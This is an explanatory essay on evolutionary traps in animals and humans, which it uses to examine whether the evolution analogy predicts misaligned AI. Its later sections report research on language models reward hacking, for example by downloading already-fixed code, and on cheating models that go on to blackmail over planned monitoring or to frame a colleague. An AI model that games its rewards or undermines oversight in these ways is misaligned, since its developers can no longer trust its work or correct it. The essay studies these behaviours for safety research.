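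A black snake generation lasts about three years, so these changes took fewer than 23 generations. The snakes differed in their response to toads from the start, since half of those that had never encountered toads refused to eat them.

These results leave some doubt about what evolved. If every snake willing to eat toads died young in each generation, the surviving adults would all refuse toads even if the refusal were not heritable. Phillips and Shine consider this unlikely, because food preferences are highly heritable in garter snakes. But they did not raise young from both regions in captivity, which would have been a more direct test. They also acknowledge that snakes in areas with toads may have evolved the ability to learn from a single bad meal. This is plausible, because *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports better avoidance learning in fish that live alongside cane toads.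 If the snakes did evolve this ability, they might still find toads appealing at first, and selection would have changed how they learn rather than what they find rewarding.

Other predators have done worse. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites. One species collapsed when the toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, including some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more alternative food.

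### Sweetness lost and regained

An inherited liking can also become irrelevant without doing harm. Mammals taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Xia Li and colleagues, 2005) reported that cats, tigers and cheetahs have a broken gene for T1R2. *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals* (Peihua Jiang and colleagues, 2012) reported broken versions in seven of 12 other carnivore species, including sea lions and spotted hyenas. The damage differed between species, which suggests that several lineages lost the gene independently. Spectacled bears, whose gene works, preferred sugar, while Asian otters, whose gene is broken, showed no preference.

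The likely explanation is relaxed selection. An animal that eats only meat gains little from tasting sugar, so a mutation that breaks the sugar receptor does hardly any harm and can spread by chance. The spread is usually slow. When a neutral mutation takes over a population, the process takes, on average, about four times as many generations as the effective population size, or 40,000 generations for an effective size of 10,000. The order of events is uncertain, however. An ancestor might have lost the ability to taste sugar first and turned to meat as a result.

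Birds also lack the gene for T1R2, yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds by transformation of the ancestral umami receptor* (Maude Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) explains how they detect its sugar. Chickens and swifts use a receptor made of T1R1 and T1R3 to taste amino acids, the building blocks of protein. In hummingbirds, many mutations have made this receptor respond to sugar. Swifts are hummingbirds' closest living relatives, so the change happened after the two lineages split tens of millions of years ago.

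Hummingbirds seem to have evolved to enjoy nectar when sugar came to trigger a reward system that already made them seek out certain foods, much as glucose came to trigger an existing dislike of bitterness in glucose-averse cockroaches. Changing what triggers a reward system may often be easier than evolving a new one.

### The butterflies of Schneider's Meadow

Edith's checkerspot is a North American butterfly that lays its eggs on different plants in different places. In Schneider's Meadow, near Carson City, Nevada, it traditionally laid them on Collinsia, a small native annual. Cattle ranching brought a European plantain, Plantago, to the meadow more than 100 years ago. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response*, report that caterpillars survived better on Plantago from the start, though they grew more slowly. Females evolved a preference for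 laying eggs on Plantago, and by 2005 all of them used it.

Cattle grazing stopped that year. Ungrazed grass then shaded the Plantago and cooled it by about 7°C, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*. This was too cold for the caterpillars, and by 2008 the population was extinct. Collinsia was still growing in drier parts of the meadow, which the loss of the cattle had not affected. Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population could have survived if some of the butterflies had still been using Collinsia.

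They call this an eco-evolutionary trap because the butterflies' adaptation made them vulnerable. Until 2005 the preference for Plantago was well aligned with fitness, so selection favoured it. But selection favours whatever works under current conditions, and it eliminated the preference for Collinsia that the butterflies would soon need.

Only one population went extinct, so this case cannot show how common such traps are. It is stronger evidence because the researchers had predicted it. According to Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm*, they warned in 1993 that the insects could come to depend on human practices that might change faster than the insects could evolve. These butterflies do evolve quickly. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer counts six populations of the species that have changed their diet over 50 years. The preference for Plantago disappeared with the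 extinct population, and in 2013 and 2014 checkerspots that fed only on Collinsia recolonised the meadow.

### Why some populations escape

A population is most likely to escape a trap if some of its members already carry a better response. Suppose a new poison appears among 10,000 animals, and those with the usual taste leave only half a successor each. If 1% of the animals avoid the poison and leave 1.1 successors each, the population falls to about 250 in eight generations and then begins to grow. (For simplicity, successors inherit their parent's taste exactly.)

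Without those 100 animals, the population disappears in about 14 generations, and about 20,000 animals ever live, including the original 10,000. If the helpful mutation again occurs in one gene copy in a million, it has about a 4% chance of ever arising. In the earlier population, which shrank by 1% per generation, it would be expected to arise about twice. Severe harm therefore makes a helpful variant spread faster if the population already has one, but leaves less time for one to appear if it doesn't.

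Generation time matters too, because people and invading species change environments over years rather than generations. These are the approximate numbers of generations in the recorded cases:

| Population | Better response already present? | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cockroaches | Probably, but rare | About 20 | Aversion to glucose |
| Black snakes | Yes, in about half | Fewer than 23 | Refusal of toads |
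| Checkerspots after 2005 | No, all used Plantago | About 3 | Extinction |

Twenty generations took the cockroaches only about four years, but the same number takes black snakes 60 years and people more than 500. The butterflies ran out of time and variation together. The comparison is also biased because biologists are more likely to study populations that survived or that someone saw disappear.

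### Sex without births

People may also be in an evolutionary trap. For most of human history, sex between fertile couples often led to children, so selection could increase births by making sex rewarding. Contraception lets people have the reward without the children, and no prediction error corrects the mismatch, just as none did with the sweet but worthless fruit.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population stable when few children die. In 2024 the rate was about 1.6 in the United States, 1.4 in Sweden and 0.75 in South Korea. If South Korea's rate lasted and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

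Modern contraception cannot fully explain the fall in birth rates. French birth rates began to fall around the time of the Revolution, and English women in the 1930s were having an average of fewer than two children, decades before the pill. Couples limited births through withdrawal, abstinence, late marriage and abortion. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, but it doesn't explain why they want fewer. The fall in births also overstates the fall in fitness, because many children used to die before they could have any of their own.

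Sex is also only one of the rewards that lead to children. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue goals that probably helped their ancestors reproduce. Status got 10 out of 10, finding a mate 8 and parenting 7. Dynomight admits to making up these numbers but bases them on real behavior, such as freezing eggs, going through difficult fertility treatment and adopting at great expense. Many people plainly want to raise children for its own sake.

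People don't seem to want as many descendants as possible. dynomight points out that donating sperm or eggs could produce far more children than ordinary family life, and mentions a Dutch man who may have fathered 1,000 this way. Few people find the idea appealing. In ancestral environments, having children required sex and pregnancy, and usually some part in raising them, so selection could not have made donation rewarding.

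### Fewer children, more descendants?

Having few children might still increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with five, and if those two do much better in life, the parents might end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. In that case, low birth rates would not be evidence that rewards are misaligned with fitness.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. Descendants of smaller families had better school results, more education and higher incomes, and the advantage was greatest for families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children. People who had more children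 also had more descendants in later generations.

This is strong evidence against the idea that small families maximised fitness in twentieth-century Sweden. Low child mortality and a welfare state that supported poorer families may have affected the result, since wealth may do more for survival where famine or disease is common. A few generations are also too short a period to reveal a benefit that appears only in a rare disaster, such as the benefit of seed dormancy in a drought. Most of these people had their children before the pill was available, so the study is more about small families in general than the effects of modern contraception.

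### Could evolution raise birth rates again?

The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. If a human generation lasts 28 years, about 2.4 generations have passed since then. A gene variant with a 1% disadvantage that started at 50% of the population would now be at about 49.4%. Even with a 20% disadvantage, it would be at about 37%. So the continued fall in birth rates is weak evidence about whether people can eventually adapt.

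Selection on family size could be fairly strong. In countries where most children survive, people differ in fitness mainly because they have different numbers of children. Suppose people average 1.6 children, with a variance of 1.6. Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so the average child has a parent with 2.6 children, one more than the average adult. If children inherit a tenth of that difference, the next generation will average 1.7 children. At that pace, reaching the replacement level of 2.1 would take five generations, or about 140 years.

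Jason Collins and Lionel Page based a forecast on this reasoning in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations had assumed in its projections that birth rates in countries with low fertility would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In their model, fertility rises over time, and the world's population grows larger than the United Nations projected.

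Their forecast depends on how much of the difference children inherit and on whether its effect stays the same. *Human fertility, molecular genetics, and natural selection in modern societies* (2015), by Felix Tropf and colleagues, estimated that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in women's number of children. But *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (2017), also by Tropf and colleagues, found that such estimates are much smaller across populations than within them. Variants associated with large families in one time and place may not be in another, in which case selection would not consistently favor the same variants.

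Birth rates have so far fallen instead. Between 2019 and 2024, Sweden's fell from about 1.7 to 1.4 births per woman and South Korea's from 0.92 to 0.75. Over the same period, the United Nations lowered its projection of world population in 2100 from 10.9 billion to 10.2 billion. Five years is far too short to refute a forecast about generations, and some of the missing births may only be postponed. But Sweden's rate fell nearly three times as much in those five years as selection would raise it in one generation in the example above.

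Children also learn ideas about family size from their parents and society, so family resemblance can affect birth rates without genetic change. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). In their model, when children tended to copy their parents' way of life, fertility rose over time, because people whose way of life included more children left more imitators. But fertility could stay low if new ways of life with few children kept appearing and spreading fast enough.

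## What the evolutionary case does and does not show about training AI

Contraception has become a standard example in arguments about artificial intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people use birth control, so perhaps an AI system will also end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans for fitness.
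2. Humans do not pursue fitness as such.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
4. So training an AI on a target need not produce an AI that pursues that target.

Much of the dispute is about the third premise, which people often leave unstated. The conclusion is compatible with training usually working. A claim that training will almost certainly fail needs more support than one example from biology.

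### From an analogy to a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the argument in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about how many copies a gene produces, and asks why she would build brains that enjoy sex whether or not it could lead to a child.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical form. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's connection strengths in small steps to improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimiser and the score its base objective. The resulting network may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans for those that do well by an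 objective of its own, called the mesa-objective. This objective is whatever produced good scores during training, rather than something a programmer wrote.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the danger with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will skilfully find the red objects instead of the doors. The fruit bat has the same problem when growers plant sweet fruit with little nourishment.

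On this account, evolution is the base optimiser, inclusive fitness is its objective, and the human brain is an optimiser with different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of the mismatch. They say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and that they offer it only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

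Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the evolutionary case much more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that developers can train an AI only through external measures, such as whether people approve of its answers, so the drives that form inside it will almost certainly diverge from human wellbeing once it has more power over its surroundings than it had in training. They compare this to sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar but provides no energy.

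*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the mechanism with squirrels that hoard nuts because they have an urge to, without any plan to survive the winter and breed. Such an urge could evolve much more easily than a brain that understood winter. Similarly, it was easier to connect taste buds to an existing reward system than to give animals a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also picks up whatever improves the score soonest, and that developers are therefore more like natural selection than like engineers. In their example, helping a user and getting the user to say that the AI helped often look the same in training data. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved.

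This explanation of taste fits Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which selection can change what an animal likes much more easily than what it knows. But in their model, liking food is good design, so a gap between reward and fitness is doubtful evidence that selection failed.

The book's claim about unpredictability also needs some qualification. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core argument as the claim that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how it evolved or was trained. Someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction could hardly have predicted sucralose, but someone who knew that the tongue detects sweetness and cannot detect calories might have predicted it quite easily. How well developers can predict an AI's behaviour will likewise depend on how much they can find out about what it has learned.

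### Did evolution have a target, and did it miss?

Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*. Suppose a breeder keeps only pale moths. Their fitness goes up, but it would be odd to say she is selecting for fitness. She is selecting for paleness, and fitness measures how strongly. Sotala thinks natural selection is similar, except that the favoured traits keep changing. For example, soot made dark moths common in English cities, and pale moths became common again when the air got cleaner.

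Seen this way, people still want much of what selection favoured. They want sex, and many want children and work hard to look after them. An AI developer can also reward the same thing throughout training, which is steadier pressure than evolution applied. Sotala suggests that the human case may even be weak evidence that trained goals last.

Sotala's objection improves the wording of the premise, but much of the worry remains. If selection favoured a taste for sugar, a person who drinks diet cola still has that taste but doesn't get the benefit that made it useful. Similarly, a developer can reward only particular outputs, such as answers that a rater likes, but cares about them because of the good they usually do. Sotala accepts a weaker form of the argument.

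Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed at all. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of gene copies, and reckons that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to cut the link between reward and reproduction, he argues, we might expect to find ruins left by other clever species that had stopped breeding, and we have found none. (He acknowledges that a species that had died out in this way would not be here to ask the question.)

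Commenters on the essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring than non-carriers, but reduces every animal's offspring as it spreads, by 5% once all of them carry it. The gene spreads to the whole population because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers. If each animal previously left one successor, it now leaves 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96. The population shrinks, so the gene fails by Cannell's count even though every animal carries it.

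Cannell's point is partly right. Humans multiplied while pursuing food, safety and family through farming, cities and industry, so their inherited rewards worked tolerably well in conditions far from the ancestral ones. This counts against the idea that proxies fail as soon as a learner becomes intelligent. It doesn't show that those rewards will keep working, and birth rates have since fallen a long way. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a developer wouldn't judge an AI by how many copies of it exist.

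### Is training more like evolution or like a lifetime?

Steven Byrnes rejects the third premise. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he proposes comparing the training of an AI with learning in one lifetime. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can.) The two comparisons line up differently:

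| In AI development | Hubinger and colleagues' comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code that developers write | No close counterpart | Genome |
| Training | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
| Score used in training | Inclusive fitness | Innate reward |
| Trained model | Brain with its own objectives | How an adult thinks and acts |

In Byrnes's version, human engineers fill the role of evolution by writing the learning algorithm and the reward themselves. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out.

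When GPT-3 was a leading language model, Byrnes supported his argument by saying that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. That claim is now dated. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues reported, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, that an outer loop had found a learning rule that beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. The loop adjusted the rule according to how much reward a population of agents earned with it, but researchers still chose what counted as reward. The outer loop in the capture-the-flag experiment described earlier went further by also changing the agents' internal rewards.

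Language models can now also work through long, unfamiliar problems while their connection strengths stay fixed. This supports the older comparison, because to that extent a finished model resembles a brain that evolution built and that now acts on its own.

If Byrnes's comparison is the better one, contraception is the wrong example, because an AI's training reward corresponds to the pleasure of eating rather than to inclusive fitness. A person feels that pleasure several times a day, but no brain ever receives a signal for inclusive fitness. Frequent feedback can keep learned values close to the reward, as when a bat stops favouring a tree that no longer bears fruit. But learners do not simply come to want reward. For example, someone who believes that heroin would feel wonderful may avoid it for that reason. A model that has learned its reward perfectly can also behave badly if its developers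 specified that reward poorly. Byrnes expects very difficult alignment problems under either comparison and says he has no idea which would make safe AI easier to build.

The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up, as human technology leapt ahead of genetic change. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans found a way to pass on a useful amount of it. AI developers already put most of their computing power into a single large model that keeps what it learns, so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap. His argument removes one reason to expect an AI's good behaviour to fail suddenly, but it could still fail gradually, since a model can meet situations that its training did not include.

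Pope also answers the ice cream example in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Nobody in ancestral environments had ice cream, so selection could not penalise a liking for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalise a model for behaving badly. But they can do this only for behaviour they have seen or thought to test, and the book's argument is mainly about behaviour that appears later.

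Evolution produced workable rewards over hundreds of millions of years in which animals with bad ones died and most species went extinct. That much failure is poor evidence of how hard the problem is for a designer who can reason about it, because evolution does everything by trial and error, including things that engineers find easy. Eyes also took an enormous number of deaths to produce, and people can build cameras. The history of brains therefore doesn't show that people would be foolish to expect success within a few attempts, but whether they can find a shortcut to a good reward is still an open question.

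### What removes a bad reward

Harmful evaluators tend to disappear from animal populations because the animals that inherit them leave fewer offspring. AI models do not reproduce in proportion to their success. A company can discard a successful model, or copy an unsuccessful one and change its reward, so the argument about animals does not carry over directly to AI.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical article on AI and natural selection, treats natural selection as a matter of degree that depends on such things as how faithful the copying is and how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations. A computer virus that spreads widely without ever mutating is a marginal case. The article argues that where people plan AI development intelligently, it is not clear that even a ruthlessly competitive market would favour selfish systems. The danger would be grave if AIs "went feral" and reproduced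 without human supervision, because ordinary natural selection would then apply.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes a similar proposal in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder can reject an aggressive puppy without waiting to see whether aggression reduces its number of descendants. Developers can also act quickly. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* estimates that they are faster than evolution by four to five orders of magnitude or more in calendar time. At that ratio, a change that takes selection 1,000 years would take developers about four days to five weeks.

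Speed helps only if the developers know which reward to fix, and models in training tend to find flaws the developers missed. Earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring is called reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, gives examples from software repair. Instead of working out how to fix a bug, an agent could download a later version of the program that already contained the fix. The developers used a separate "hack agent" to look for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it could find no more.

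*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar, larger effort. Its developers checked their training tasks in advance, but report that the real test came during training, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximise reward. They merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks. Some tasks had leaked the answers, and one collection lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

A search that finds no loopholes can still have missed many. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular loophole each time it attempts a task, a screening agent that makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never finding it. A training run with a million attempts would find it about 1,000 times, even if reward did not make the exploit more common. Developers still have an advantage over natural selection, which has no inspector, but they have to keep inspecting while training continues.

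Testing, withdrawal and the market filter out misaligned models after training. A company can test a model and cancel its release if it behaves badly, whereas a maladapted animal gets no trial before it has to survive and reproduce. But the company has to choose to act on the test results, and cancelling a release does not by itself change whatever in the training produced the behaviour.

The market removes products that customers dislike, not necessarily those that serve them badly. According to If Anyone Builds It, training often reinforced language models for flattering their users. If customers enjoy flattery and companies copy the chatbots that sell best, the average chatbot will flatter more with each new round of products, whether or not this helps users. Unlike natural selection, a developer can decide to stop rewarding flattery while it is still popular, though this may drive away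 some customers.

### Does learning to cheat spread?

A language model that learns to cheat might start behaving badly in other ways, because the text it learns from connects cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. A bat that is fooled by worthless fruit does not start treating its relatives worse. We can learn little about this possibility from evolution, and researchers have begun to test it directly.

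In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The instructions included hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they also trained models on a version with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition four or five times because training outcomes vary.

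The researchers then measured misalignment in settings unrelated to programming. The overall score was the average of ten numbers. Eight were ratings from conversations in which another AI probed the model for bad behaviour. The ninth was how often, in 100 trials, the model responded in a misaligned way, such as by blackmail, to plans for a system that would monitor it. The last was how often it framed a colleague for misconduct to expand its own role.

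Models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as they learned. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. In another condition, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case. Those models also cheated, but their scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. The same exploit therefore had quite different effects depending on how the instructions described it, which no theory based on reward alone would predict.

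Other results are less clear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did related work at the UK AI Security Institute, using four models from two families with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the outcome as consistent cheating that spread inconsistently to other conduct. Misalignment was low on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues agree that wide error bars make it hard to say much about the effect of permissive instructions, and Jose and Stastny note that the institute's team found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

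The evidence is firmer that reward exploitation itself spreads. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to exploit rewards in its test environment also did so robustly in domains they had not trained on. A model can thus exploit rewards more widely without becoming hostile to people, so the two outcomes need separate tests.

Jose and Stastny also asked whether developers could protect a model in advance. Before the programming tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This seemed to work, in that the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, kept to this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating.

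But once it had learned to cheat, it scored worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, and the other models' five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Chance alone would put the four highest of the nine scores in its group only once in 126 times. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse in the test about monitoring.

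The researchers suspect that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with misconduct. When they used other documents to create a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat did start to reason that way more often. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and the documents were few by the standards of commercial training. Still, they show a weakness in using tests as a filter, because a developer who had only questioned the model about its attitudes would have concluded that it was safe to continue training.
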